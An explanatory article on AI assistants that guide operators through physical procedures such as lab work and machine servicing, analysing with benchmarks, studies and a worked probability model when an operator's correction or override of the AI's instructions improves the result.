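# Correcting and Overriding an AI That Guides a Procedure: When It Helps and When It Hurts

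## What does it mean to contest an AI's instructions during a procedure?

A guided procedure is a task with ordered steps that a person, the operator, carries out while an artificial intelligence (AI) assistant gives instructions for each step. The operator may be a technician servicing a machine, a biologist editing genes in cultured cells or a nurse taking an ultrasound scan. The assistant runs on a headset, smart glasses or a tablet, and gives instructions as speech or as text over the operator's view of the work. Contesting an instruction means telling the assistant that the instruction is wrong, or doing something different. An operator who does either may be catching the assistant's mistake or making a new one, so letting operators object won't necessarily improve the work.

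Step-by-step guidance on smart glasses is older than the current assistants. *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey by Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), traces it to devices of the 2010s such as Google Glass Enterprise Edition, which showed factory and field workers task software on a small display. Those devices could not give feedback based on live perception. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers built large collections of first-person video, and according to the survey, the main question then shifted from whether glasses could record a task to whether software could infer how far the wearer had got. Commercial tools for building such assistants are recent. NVIDIA's *Hands Free, AIs Forward* announces a public beta of a software library for this purpose and names Siemens as a company exploring it, in a research context, for factory maintenance.

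### The loop

In this example, a technician replaces the filter in a laboratory machine while an AI assistant in her headset talks her through the job's 20 steps. She closes the inlet valve at step 4, bleeds off the pressure at step 6, and unscrews the filter housing at step 7. In steps 8 to 14, she takes out the old cartridge and seats the new one. She reopens the valve at step 17, tests for leaks at step 18, and resets the service counter at step 20. The machine is invented, but the assistant has the same parts as real systems.

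The AI holds a list of the 20 steps, or a graph if the order can vary. It also keeps a state estimate, which covers the steps done so far and the current condition of the work. It uses both to produce an instruction, and it may then inspect the result before moving on.

The state estimate is the delicate part. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how APEX, a Harvard group's headset system for the clean rooms where engineers make microscopic devices, produces one. A planning model writes the step list before work begins. During the work, a second model turns each video frame into a list of visible equipment and a description of what the operator's hands are doing. A third model lists three sub-actions that would complete the step it last predicted and checks for evidence of each. The estimate advances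 only if this model finds all three complete. The third model then outputs the three most likely steps, each with a confidence score between zero and one that it generates itself. A fourth model logs what happened, compares it with what the step requires, and issues guidance or an alert.

That log then serves as long-term memory for predicting the next step, so a wrong step in the log can become evidence for the step after it.

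Zhang and colleagues put the general loop into one line:

(yₜ, sₜ₊₁, αₜ) = F(oₜ, sₜ, qₜ; B)

*o* is the recent stream of observations (video, sound, motion), *s* is the stored state, *q* is what the user wants, whether stated or inferred, and *B* is the limits of the device, such as battery and network. The function *F* returns feedback *y*, optional actions *α* such as writing a log entry, and a new stored state. Because *s* is both an input and an output of *F*, an error in it carries into the next moment unless something in *o* or *q* removes it. The operator's objection can enter as sound in *o* or as intent in *q*, but whether it changes *s* depends on how the developers built *F*.

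Suppose that at step 4 the technician puts her hand on the valve, but a colleague interrupts her and she never turns it. Because the camera recorded her hand on the valve, the step is marked as done in the state estimate. She bleeds off the pressure at step 6, but it builds up again because the inlet is still open. At step 7 the assistant tells her to unscrew the housing, which is now pressurised. She sees from the gauge that something is wrong.

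### Open-loop, sensor-corrected and two-way guidance

What happens next depends on what can change the instructions. Guidance is open-loop if nothing the operator does or says changes it. A printed manual is open-loop, and so is a recording that reads out the 20 steps in order. The recording would reach "unscrew the housing" whatever state the valve was in.

Sensor-corrected guidance changes with what cameras or other sensors detect, but not with what the operator says. *Pro²Assist* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to continuously estimate the user's place in a task from first-person video and determine whether to offer help. The test prompts in *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* (2026) include none of the user's words. They tell the model to use the current view and its own earlier guidance, and either to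 give one short instruction or to stay silent.

*Proactive Conversational Assistant for a Procedural Manual Task* (2026) describes a furniture-assembly assistant whose software tracks progress by counting activities recognised from audio and motion sensors. After six screws, the software infers that the two long frames are in place and that the short frame comes next. If the user starts drilling instead, it prompts the language model to say that the drilling is premature and that all ten screws come first. The user can talk to the assistant and get answers, but the counters determine the step number. A user with a good reason to drill early would presumably hear the same message as one who had lost count.

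Two-way guidance also responds to the operator's reports and objections. *ProcAgent* (2026), for example, checks each event the camera detects against a finite-state model of the task, which lists the conditions the task can be in and the moves allowed between them. When perception and the task model conflict, the user is the final authority. If the user says an instruction is incorrect or unclear, the agent discusses it briefly with them, then revises its answer or defers to their judgement.

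Two-way guidance requires more than a microphone. The simplest sample agent in NVIDIA's *Building AI Agents for AR Glasses and XR Devices* transcribes the wearer's speech, analyses the latest camera frame and returns a spoken answer. The wearer can say anything to it, but this sequence includes no record of steps that an objection could change.

### What the operator can send back

Back at the housing, the technician has five ways to respond, and they differ in what they ask of the assistant.

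She can ask a question, such as "Did I close the inlet valve?" A question makes no claim about the valve, so an assistant with a faulty state estimate will tell her that she closed it. She can report what she has done or what she sees, such as "The gauge is at two bar." This gives the assistant evidence without her saying that anyone is wrong, and good software would detect that two bar is incompatible with step 6 being complete. She can also correct the assistant by telling it that it is wrong: "No, the valve is still open. Go back to step 4." The assistant's software then determines the response, which may be to revise the estimate, ask for a look at the valve, or repeat the instruction.

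Overriding an instruction means acting against it, whether or not the assistant agrees. For example, the technician leaves the housing on and closes the valve. Finally, she can stop the job with the housing still on. Stopping doesn't commit her to a view about which step is right, and it is useful when she knows only that the gauge reading makes no sense.

Correction and override are easy to confuse because people often do both at once. A correction works only if the software can take it in, but an operator can override any guidance, even a printed manual, because the operator does the physical work. The type of guidance affects what happens after an override. With two-way guidance, the technician can explain why she went back to the valve, and the next instruction can start from there. With sensor-corrected guidance, the software may detect the closed valve through the camera and adjust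 its instructions, or it may treat her detour as a mistake and direct her back to the housing.

An override also doesn't have to be correct. It is valid if the instruction was wrong, as it was here, and false if the instruction was right. If the valve had been shut and the gauge faulty, the technician's refusal to unscrew the housing would have been a false override, but a reasonable one given what she could see.

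Software also has trouble telling the two apart while the job is running. *FLUID* (2026) labels what instructors and users do during guided tasks. It marks a user's action as valid, as a deviation, or as ambiguous when there isn't enough evidence to decide. A live assistant watching the technician turn away from the housing will often lack that evidence. The scheme has a separate label for an instructor repairing a user's error, but it gives an instructor's repair of its own instruction the same label as hesitations and abandoned starts. That may be reasonable for ordinary teaching, but it makes contested instructions harder to study, because the instructor's repairs of its own instructions matter most there and the label doesn't distinguish them from verbal stumbles.

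### Two current systems: LabOS and APEX

LabOS comes from a group led by Le Cong at Stanford and Mengdi Wang at Princeton. *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes glasses weighing under 85 grams that stream what a scientist sees and hears to a server. The server calls a vision-language model on clips of about five to ten seconds, and the glasses then show or speak the next step, or a warning about a problem such as a lapse in sterile technique or a wrong incubation time. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a warning that flashes as the wearer reaches for the wrong tube, before the mistake happens. But reaching for a tube takes a second or two, so at that rate of calls many quick errors would be over before the model had processed them.

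The wearer can interact with LabOS by gesture or voice. Cong and colleagues do not describe a way for the wearer to tell the system that its step estimate is wrong, or how the system would respond. In their paper, "error correction" means that the system corrects the scientist.

The performance claims are the developers' own. Their largest model detected errors with over 90% accuracy on held-out laboratory data, while general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had scored only about 2 out of 5 on the group's error-spotting test. Cong told Scientific American that he could not tell the results of junior scientists with a week of LabOS training from those of experts. In the same article, Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto scientist outside the project, called the direction promising but said that common standards and validation would be critical. Stanford lists the technology as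 a lab prototype on its licensing page, *Multi-modal AI Laboratory Intelligence Platform for Experiment Capture, Analysis, And Automation*. NVIDIA announced that a company called Rana is introducing LabOS on NVIDIA's library, with support for glasses from Meta, Rokid and VITURE.

APEX gives its operator more ways to interact with the system. Before entering the clean room, the user develops the protocol with the planning model over several rounds, giving feedback that shapes the step list. During fabrication, the user can ask about progress at any point, and the system answers from its log. Lin and colleagues describe no way to correct the system's step estimate during the work. By the definitions above, APEX is therefore two-way during planning and sensor-corrected during fabrication, when the operator can also ask questions. Asking helps an operator who has lost track of the current step,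 but it doesn't help if the system's estimate is wrong, because the answer comes from the log that contains the error.

APEX's developers report that novices using it completed a plasma-etching procedure about as productively as experienced users, while novices with only the equipment manual often failed to finish. APEX combined live step tracking, expert demonstrations, alerts and answers to questions, so comparing it with a manual doesn't show how much any means of responding to the assistant contributed. The developers also report 51% higher accuracy in tracking steps than general models, but the comparison models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano, are now well behind the best models and received only the step list and a video frame. Jia Liu, who supervised the study, co-founded a company called AIScientists, and several authors work for a firm that developed the headset software.

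### Automated checks and the two ways to misjudge them

Either system can also run an automated check, which inspects a step or a result and passes or rejects it. In one APEX demonstration, the operator had entered 100 watts for 10 seconds when the procedure called for 50 watts for 30 seconds, and the headset displayed an alert with the required values. In the filter job, a check at step 18 might read a pressure sensor and show a green tick if the housing holds pressure.

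Checks are sometimes wrong too. Lin and colleagues reported that APEX averaged 96% accuracy across four kinds of etching error, which they had selected and then tested in five trials each. If that rate carried over to the filter job, with one independent judgement per step, the chance of at least one wrong judgement in 20 steps would be about 56%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and the filter job is not plasma etching, but the estimate shows why an operator still has something to contest when accuracy per step is high. A check that compares the work with a written procedure also inherits any fault in that procedure. If the sheet had given the wrong wattage, the alert would have rejected the right setting.

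People can misjudge such a system in two ways. Overreliance is following or accepting the machine when it is wrong, such as by unscrewing the pressurised housing or trusting a green tick despite a visible drip. Underreliance is rejecting the machine when it is right, as when the technician takes apart a sound housing because she doubts the tick. A false override is an act of underreliance. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a technician who becomes more willing to refuse instructions will tend to refuse more good ones as well as more bad ones, unless she also gets better at telling them apart.

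Two questions remain, and they need different evidence. The first is whether letting people correct or override the assistant improves the result, such as filters that don't leak or wafers that meet their specifications. The second is whether automated checks change how carefully people check for themselves. A technician may have an excellent way to correct the assistant but never use it, because she has come to rely on the green tick and stopped looking at the gauge. Or she may watch the gauge closely and see that the assistant has lost its place in the procedure, but have no way to change the next instruction.

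## When can a correction or an override improve the result?

The technician at the pressurised housing had a gauge that contradicted the assistant. Many wrong instructions come with no such evidence. If the assistant gives too low a tightening torque for the new housing, a novice will use that figure and discover the error only when the housing leaks, at step 18 or a week later. Being free to object doesn't help her, because she has no reason to. So the value of letting an operator correct or override the assistant depends on which errors she can see and how often she objects when the assistant is right.

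### Who can see the error?

*Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark of real-time assistants for everyday life, sorts failures by which part of the job went wrong: deciding when to step in, reading the situation, tracking events over time, doing what the user asked, or producing usable output. This helps developers find the faulty component. When an instruction is disputed, however, it matters more whether the operator can see the error from her position.

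| Error | Example in the filter job | Who can see it | What she needs to put it right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong state estimate | The assistant has the inlet valve down as closed, but it is open | Anyone who remembers her own actions or reads the gauge | Usually only what she already knows |
| Instruction that contradicts the equipment | "Press the red button" on a machine without one | Anyone who can inspect the machine | The right control, which a novice may not know |
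| Bad timing | "Unscrew the housing" while she is still bleeding off pressure | The operator, if the instruction is early or late; often nobody, if a warning never comes | Often only patience |
| Wrong plan or quantity | Too low a torque | Usually only an expert | Expert knowledge |

A wrong state estimate is often the easiest error to catch, because it concerns something the operator has just done. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people used AI-rewritten instructions to assemble, operate and troubleshoot household products. One participant asked how to attach panels A and D, but the AI explained how to secure panel F. Participants usually noticed when the AI drifted from the current step, and they recovered by asking again. The open valve is harder to catch because the technician was interrupted with her hand on it, so she too may remember closing it.

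The best-known example of an AI instruction that contradicts the equipment comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. While the team was designing the study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio as well as text, and it frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the team switched to ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model that volunteers queried by text. The team observed this informally during preparations, and the experiment itself did not measure how often such errors occur.

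If the AI tells a user to press a button that the machine doesn't have, she can see that the button is missing and will almost certainly refuse the instruction. But she still has to work out which control to use instead, and a novice may have to guess.

Whether an error is visible also depends on the operator. The AI in *Lost in Instructions* described mesh panels and an AM/PM slider that did not exist, and the blind participants went looking for them. It also got concrete details wrong, such as the order of steps for setting a timer, and those errors often blocked progress until the participant had corrected several steps. Participants in *Not Seeing the Whole Picture* (2026), who had visual impairments and were building their own assistive devices from a kit, had even less information for spotting errors. The assistant told one of them that it would deliver temperature updates through a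 sound module that could not speak temperature readings. Invented features like this left several participants confused about why their devices failed. An operator who is confused in this way may blame herself or the kit and never contest the instruction.

An operator will notice an instruction that arrives before she has finished, and she can wait. An override can't fix a missing warning, because she has nothing to refuse, although she can ask a question if she feels unsure. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of live guidance, includes an example from a video of someone making pizza in a mug. As the cook reaches for the salt, the correct response is a warning to use a clean, dry measuring spoon. GPT-5.2 gave no response, and Gemini 3.1 Pro praised the cook and moved on to the baking soda.

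Wrong plans and quantities are the hardest errors for a novice to spot. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) found that assistants often gave incorrect answers to questions that needed outside knowledge, such as which ingredient could replace another. People ask such questions because they don't know the answer, so they are often the least able to spot a wrong one. Most users in that analysis also followed the steps in order and rarely used the question-and-answer feature.

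### How often do current assistants get it wrong?

Benchmarks of live guidance play recorded video to a model and test whether it speaks at the right moments and says the right thing. Liu and colleagues assembled 2,458 videos of cooking, object handling, everyday tasks and fitness. At each test moment, the model receives the last 60 seconds of video and a record of the guidance so far, and must either speak or stay silent. Gemini 3 Pro had the best balance between speaking and staying silent. It wrongly stayed silent at 22% of all test moments, or about 35% of those that needed a response, and spoke at about 52% of the moments that called for silence.

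The content of Gemini 3 Pro's responses was weaker where the operator most needed help. The model scored 33 out of 100 for routine instructions, 20 for pointing out errors and 23 for corrective advice, with missed responses counted as zero.

These figures overstate the models' performance, because the standard test gives them a correct record of earlier guidance. On a sample of 100 videos, Liu and colleagues replaced that record with the model's own earlier output. Missed responses rose from 23% to 36% of test moments for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 6% to 51% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8. Early mistakes made the record less reliable, and the models' later responses depended on it.

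In *Plan, Watch, Recover*, Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues at Meta (2026) found a similar weakness in timing. They scored models from 0 to 1 on a measure that falls to zero if a model always speaks or never does. Without special training, no model averaged above 0.51, not even Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two open models they trained for the task reached 0.76 and 0.83. The newest of these benchmarks, in *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding*, uses the same measure on a scale of 0 to 100. On step-level guidance, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 59, GPT-5.4 mini 51 and Claude Haiku 4.5 23, while a small open model reached 72 after training. That test did not include the leading companies' larger models.

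Giving a model a plan can make it flag fewer mistakes. For part of their benchmark, Kundu and colleagues had people wear smart glasses and follow scripts that contained deliberate mistakes, such as skipping or swapping steps. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 72.1% of these deviations without a plan, but only 28.4% with a plan written by a model. A correct plan raised this only to 30.3%. The researchers suggest that a plan biases untrained models towards silence. The higher rate without a plan may also come partly from interrupting too readily, since GPT-5.2 reached 99.2% without a plan by interrupting almost constantly.

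The team's own trained system caught 78.7% of deviations with the plan it had produced and 99.6% with a correct one. The video and the model watching it were the same in both conditions, so the plan accounts for the difference. Because these plans also record which step is current, the difference reflects both wrong steps and wrong estimates of the current step. Even so, it suggests that better cameras alone won't remove the errors that novices find hardest to see.

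On a curated dataset, *Pro²Assist* reports 93.6% accuracy in naming the current step and 77.2% in judging how far along the step was. The developers trained the system on another part of the same dataset. In recordings of 20 people wearing the glasses, VideoLLM-online, an off-the-shelf model for streaming video, named the right step only 32.6% of the time. Pro²Assist did better in those recordings, but its step accuracy fell by more than 20% when the developers removed a check that compares each new prediction with earlier ones.

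None of these figures measures how likely an operator is to receive a wrong instruction. The benchmarks used recordings of completed actions, so nobody followed the models' advice. *Pro²Assist* did show its messages to people while they worked, but its figures above measure how well it recognised steps. *PROVIA* (2026) also criticises GuideMe and Plan, Watch, Recover for not reporting how often speaking is wrong. GuideMe does count false alarms, but its standard test selects the moments when guidance is due and adds a sample of moments when it isn't, so the count can't be converted into errors per instruction in a real session.

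Timing scores may also overstate how much a model relies on the video. A model that has learned roughly how long steps take can speak at plausible moments without using the video, but its timing will be wrong when the operator is slow or interrupted. To guard against such shortcuts, PROVIA requires a mistake detector to beat controls that use only the step number, the elapsed time and prior frequencies. *Speak When You See It* (2026) extends the idea to interactive guidance and argues that assistants should wait for visible evidence that a step is complete.

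The large models in these tests are also older than the best ones now available. The error rate could plausibly be a few per cent for a specialised system on a familiar procedure, and far higher for a general model on unfamiliar equipment. It is safer to treat the error rate as a variable and ask how high it must be before overriding begins to improve the result.

### The gain per step

If an operator follows every instruction, and a step succeeds if and only if its instruction is right, then each step succeeds with probability 1 − *e*, where *e* is the chance that an instruction is wrong.

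Now let her override. When the instruction is wrong, she overrides it with probability *h*, and her replacement action is right with probability *r*. She therefore rescues a share *e·h·r* of all steps. When the instruction is right, she overrides it anyway with probability *f*, and this does no harm with probability *s*. She therefore spoils a share (1 − *e*)·*f*·(1 − *s*). The gain per step is the difference:

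gain = *e·h·r* − (1 − *e*)·*f*·(1 − *s*)

As an example, let *h* = 0.6, *r* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 and *s* = 0. The operator refuses 60% of wrong instructions, and 80% of her replacements work. She also refuses 5% of right instructions, and each of those refusals ruins the step. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study.

If 10% of instructions are wrong, she rescues 4.8% of all instructions and spoils 4.5%, a net gain of 0.3 percentage points. If only 2% are wrong, she rescues about 1% and spoils 4.9%, a net loss of 3.9 percentage points. Out of 1,000 instructions in the second case, she refuses 12 of the 20 wrong ones and puts about 10 right, but she also refuses 49 of the 980 right ones and spoils all 49. She breaks even when about 9.4% of instructions are wrong (*e* ≈ 0.094).

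Small losses in accuracy at each step become large ones over a whole procedure. If a procedure has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, an operator who always follows an assistant with a 2% error rate finishes correctly about 67% of the time. With overriding, that falls to 29%. In the table below, *h* stays at 0.6 and *r* at 0.8 while the other values change.

| Wrong instructions (*e*) | Right instructions refused (*f*) | Harmless refusals (*s*) | Gain per step | All 20 steps right, always following | All 20 steps right, with overriding |
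| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5% | 0% | +0.056 | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 0% | +0.003 | 12% | 13% |
| 2% | 5% | 0% | −0.039 | 67% | 29% |
| 2% | 1% | 0% | −0.0002 | 67% | 66% |
| 2% | 5% | 90% | +0.005 | 67% | 73% |

Rearranging the formula shows how well the operator must tell wrong instructions from right ones. Overriding pays only if

*h/f* > (1 − *e*)·(1 − *s*) / (*e·r*)

With the values above and a 10% error rate, the operator must be about 11 times as likely to refuse a wrong instruction as a right one for her refusals to improve the result. The operator in the example is 12 times as likely, so she just meets this threshold. The threshold rises as the assistant becomes more accurate. At a 2% error rate it is about 61 times, and the same operator would no longer meet it.

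Catching more errors wouldn't be enough on its own at that rate. If she caught every wrong instruction and always knew the right action, but still refused 5% of right instructions and each refusal did its full harm, the gain would be −0.029. Making false overrides rarer or less harmful would help more, and making them less harmful may be easier. For example, a technician who doubts the instruction to unscrew the housing can check the valve first. If the assistant was right, she has lost a minute and the filter job still succeeds. If she had skipped the step or improvised a different one, the whole job could have failed.

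The same formula covers corrections, in which the operator objects and the assistant replies, if two of its terms change meaning. The term *r* becomes the chance that the assistant's revised instruction is right. The harmless share *s* now includes cases in which the operator objects wrongly, the assistant keeps to its instruction, and she accepts it. A correction can therefore check the operator's own judgement, but not if the assistant gives way to every objection. If the assistant never revises its instructions, *r* is zero.

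Adding the operator's words to the conversation may not be enough to change the guidance. In a separate test, *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* put a mid-task request for more or less detail into the dialogue history. A model that had to adapt from that history scored below 19 out of 100 on all four kinds of change. When separate software read the request and selected the level of detail, the scores were between 58 and 86. The researchers attribute the difference to the earlier guidance, which was all at the old level of detail. A long record of confident wrong guidance could outweigh an objection in the same way, though the test used requests about detail rather than objections.

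A wrong state estimate can produce a run of wrong instructions, and a single successful correction ends the run. The formula leaves out this advantage. The operator also gets several chances to notice the error. With a 60% chance at each of three steps, she would catch it at least once about 94% of the time. That figure assumes the chances are independent, which is optimistic because someone who misreads the gauge once may well misread it again. It also assumes that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, and in the filter job the third wrong instruction might be to unscrew the housing.

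### Unequal costs and second chances

The formula treats every failed step alike, but unscrewing a pressurised housing could injure the technician, while wrongly refusing to unscrew a safe one wastes a few minutes. If following a wrong instruction is *k* times as bad as a harmful false override, the rescued share should be multiplied by *k*. With a 2% error rate and the other values from the worked example, overriding improves the result on balance once *k* exceeds about 5. This is a reason to give technicians broad freedom to refuse instructions at dangerous steps, even when the assistant is accurate. But refusing can also be the more dangerous choice. A technician who refuses a correct instruction to depressurise the machine creates the danger she was trying to avoid.

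Stopping is often the least risky way to refuse an instruction because no other action takes its place. But some procedures depend on timing. In the Los Alamos protocol, participants had to let the bacteria grow to a certain density and then add a chemical that switches on production of the protein. The bacteria keep growing during a pause, so a long one at that point could take them past the intended density.

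A second attempt can reduce the harm from both kinds of mistake, because someone can repeat a failed step successfully. Among the five Los Alamos participants who had ChatGPT, three finished on the first attempt, and one of the other two finished on the second. Romero-Severson and colleagues also gave participants brief expert guidance before the second attempt, so the extra success can't be attributed to the retry alone, and five people are too few to establish a rate.

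Suppose the operator notices and repairs 80% of failed steps, whatever caused them. With a 2% error rate, the chance of completing all 20 steps becomes 92% if she always follows and 79% if she overrides as in the worked example. The gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 13, but following is still better because repairs reduce both kinds of failure in the same proportion.

In practice the proportions probably differ. An operator who refused a right instruction and sees a bad result can still go back and follow it, but one who followed a wrong instruction has no alternative to try, and the assistant may already have marked the step as done. Where steps are easy to repeat, this difference favours letting people override the assistant, though none of the studies above measures it.

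### Objections that come too late

An operator's objection also has to come while the mistake can still be corrected, which is when *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) aims to warn people. In the formula, *h* should therefore count only the wrong instructions that she refuses before the damage. If she would notice 60% of wrong instructions, but the evidence for half of those appears only after she has acted, *h* is 0.3, and the break-even error rate rises from about 9% to 17%.

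Faster software solves part of this problem. Pro²Assist kept its inference delay within half a second in real use. How often a system checks the video also matters. When Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check every two seconds instead of every second, its overall score fell by about 7 points out of 100 because it missed fast actions. Human instructors treat urgent problems differently from routine guidance. *Speak When You See It* cites recordings in which they stepped in at once for critical mistakes.

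A correction takes longer than an override because the operator has to speak and wait for an answer. It therefore suits steps that last minutes, such as an incubation, better than a two-second pour, where she needs to stop pouring first and discuss the problem afterwards. Some evidence also arrives late, however fast the software is. In the filter job, for example, the gauge shows the open valve only after the pressure has had time to build up again.

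### Shared blind spots and the assistant's record

The worked example gives every wrong instruction the same 60% chance of refusal, but real errors vary in how likely they are to be refused. When the assistant improves, the visible errors may disappear first, as the red button error seems to have done when the Los Alamos team changed models.

Suppose that 8% of instructions contain a visible error, which the operator refuses 70% of the time, and another 2% contain an error that only an expert would notice, which she refuses 20% of the time. She therefore refuses 60% of wrong instructions overall, as before, and the gain is again +0.003. A new model then removes all the visible errors. The error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but her chance of refusing a wrong instruction falls from 60% to 20%, because only the obscure errors remain. The gain drops to −0.046, and she now completes all 20 steps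 about 26% of the time with overriding, compared with 67% if she followed every instruction.

A novice who learned the procedure from the same manual that supplied the assistant's step list will accept the manual's errors when the assistant repeats them. An expert who has serviced the machine for years has independent evidence, so her *h* and *r* are both higher for wrong plans and quantities. A single figure for all operators does not show this difference, and a rule about overriding that helps the expert may hurt the novice on the same machine.

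An operator's willingness to refuse also changes with experience. After 200 right instructions, she may stop looking at the gauge, which lowers *h*. After an instruction to press a button that doesn't exist, she may doubt the next ten, which raises *f*. Frequent needless interruptions could also raise *f*. These effects are plausible, but only experiments can show how large they are, or how often people refuse wrong instructions and turn out to be right. *Generative Tutorial* (2026), which tested AI-generated visual instructions with 24 people, leaves the effect of different errors on users' interpretations and actions to future work.

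Trusting the AI more can improve the result. If the error rate is 2%, *r* = 0.8, and every false override does harm, an operator who refuses 90% of wrong instructions and 10% of right ones has a gain of −0.084. One who refuses 30% of wrong instructions and 0.2% of right ones has a gain of +0.003. The second operator lets most errors through but does better because she objects only on strong evidence.

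Her habits become harmful when the error rate changes without her noticing. If the laboratory buys a new version of the machine and 20% of the assistant's instructions no longer fit it, she will rescue about 5% of steps. An operator who still refused 60% of wrong instructions would rescue nearly 10%.

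## Does two-way guidance beat one-way guidance in direct tests?

A direct test would give two groups the same AI but let only one group change the assistant's guidance by speaking. Psychologists ran similar experiments with human instructors long before AI assistants existed.

In *Some Effects of Feedback on Communication*, Leavitt and Mueller (1951) had instructors describe patterns of rectangles to students, who tried to draw them. The rules ranged from keeping the instructor out of sight and the students silent to letting students interrupt and ask whatever they liked. As the rules allowed more feedback, the drawings became more accurate, and both instructors and students became more confident. The task took longer when students could ask questions freely, though the extra time shrank with practice.

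In *Speaking While Monitoring Addressees for Understanding*, Clark and Krych (2004) had a director explain to a builder how to make ten Lego models. Some directors could see the builder's workspace, and others could talk with the builder but not see the workspace. A third group recorded their instructions for builders to follow later. Pairs worked much more slowly when the director couldn't see the workspace, and builders who followed recordings made many more errors. When the director could see the workspace, builders often communicated without words, for example by holding a block over a spot, and directors responded by changing what they were saying mid-sentence.

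In the Lego study, a recording gave open-loop guidance and a director in conversation with the builder gave two-way guidance. The study didn't test the human equivalent of sensor-corrected guidance, a director who could see the blocks but not hear the builder, so it doesn't show how much speech adds once the instructor can see the work. The directors also knew what the finished model should look like, so the builders' feedback mostly had to clear up misunderstandings and didn't have to correct wrong instructions.

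### Twenty novices and an espresso machine

In the closest test of an AI assistant, Arakawa, Patidar and colleagues (*Scaling Context-Aware Task Assistants that Learn from Demonstration*, 2025) asked 20 people to make a latte on an espresso machine they had never used. Each wore a smartwatch that picked up sound and wrist movement, and earbuds for talking to the assistant. There was no camera. The job had 19 steps, from attaching the filter to washing it. Participants saw the list of steps and a video demonstration first, and they could work in any logical order. The assistant answered questions but didn't read out every step, so participants depended on it less than the technician in the filter job does.

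Each participant used one of two versions. Both used the watch to track the user's progress and the machine's manual to answer questions. The passive version was sensor-corrected, so nothing the user said could change the tracker's estimate of the current step. The collaborative version was two-way, so what the user said could change the estimate. It also gave reminders and, when the estimate was uncertain, asked what the user was doing.

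### How the user's words change the state estimate

The tracker keeps a set of hypotheses about the sequence of steps the user has taken so far and gives each one a weight, rather than committing to a single step. One hypothesis might be that the user has attached the filter, ground the coffee and been brewing for ten seconds. Another might be that the user is still grinding. As sound and movement data arrive, a classifier estimates how well they match each step. The tracker adjusts the weights using these estimates, how likely each step is to follow another, and how long people usually spend on each step. If the data show nothing distinctive, it assumes the user is still on the same step.

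When someone speaks, a language model reads the conversation and determines whether it reveals the current step, a past step, a future step or nothing about steps. The tracker then sets the weight of every hypothesis that contradicts this information to zero. In simplified form,

new weight of *H* ∝ old weight of *H* × *c*(*H*)

where *c*(*H*) is 1 if hypothesis *H* fits what the user said and 0 if it doesn't. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the remaining weights must be rescaled to add up to one.

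Suppose the technician in the filter job had this tracker. It gives a weight of 0.7 to the hypothesis that she has closed the valve and is bleeding off pressure, 0.2 to the hypothesis that she skipped the valve and is bleeding off pressure, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that she is still at the valve. She says, "I haven't closed the valve yet." The weight of the first hypothesis drops to zero, and the other two weights rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

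Users can help the assistant track their progress without objecting to anything it says. They do so when they ask what to do after washing their hands, or answer a reminder with "not yet". Even an "OK" can help. In one of Arakawa and colleagues' examples, the assistant tells the user what comes next if they are at step 2, the user says "OK", and the tracker keeps only the hypotheses consistent with that reply. This saves effort, but a user who agrees without thinking can confirm a wrong estimate.

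Setting weights to zero assumes that reports are never wrong. If the technician had closed the valve and forgotten, her report would eliminate the true hypothesis. Later sensor evidence could not restore it, because multiplying a weight of zero always gives zero. If the tracker instead allowed for one report in ten being wrong, the probability that she had closed the valve would fall to about 0.21. A sensor reading ten times as likely with the valve closed as with it open would then raise it to about 0.72.

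### What improved, and what may not have

| Measure | Passive version | Collaborative version | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-tracking accuracy | 45.4% | 71.3% | Yes |
| Inappropriate responses | 27.1% | 9.4% | Yes |
| Usability rating (out of 100) | 68.5 | 83.3 | Yes |
| Things the user said, per session | 19.6 | 12.7 | No |
| Completion time | 634 seconds | 482 seconds | No |
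| Participants who failed the task | 2 | 1 | Too few to tell |

The tracking result is the most secure. The measure penalises both missed and wrongly assigned moments, and weights every step equally, however short. Arakawa and colleagues left out the moments when people were talking, so the improvement must have lasted between conversations. The gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

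Better tracking also produced better answers, with inappropriate responses falling by almost two-thirds. Most inappropriate responses came from a wrong estimate of the current step, especially when the user asked something vague such as "What is the next step?" The drop is large, though this measure is more subjective than the tracking score because the researchers themselves judged which responses were inappropriate.

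People using the passive version could still get a good answer by including the missing information in their question. One participant learned to say that they had finished brewing before asking what came next. The language model could use that statement in its reply, but the tracker didn't store it, so the next vague question could fail in the same way. Another participant complained of having to "narrate everything every time". In effect, the experiment compared statements that improved only one answer with statements that also improved later ones.

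It is much less clear whether the collaborative version helped people make lattes faster or more reliably. Completion times varied so much that the published figures are compatible with anything from it adding about a minute to it saving about six. There were only three failures, split two to one, which is as even as a split of three can be. If the true failure rates were 20% and 10%, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

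Judging by the failures, little can be read into that count. One person with the passive version forgot the cleaning, and another forgot to place a cup. The person who failed with the collaborative version caught the espresso in the milk jug and steamed the milk in the cup. A watch can't see which container is which, and someone who doesn't realize they have swapped them won't know to report it.

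### Reminders, questions and false reports

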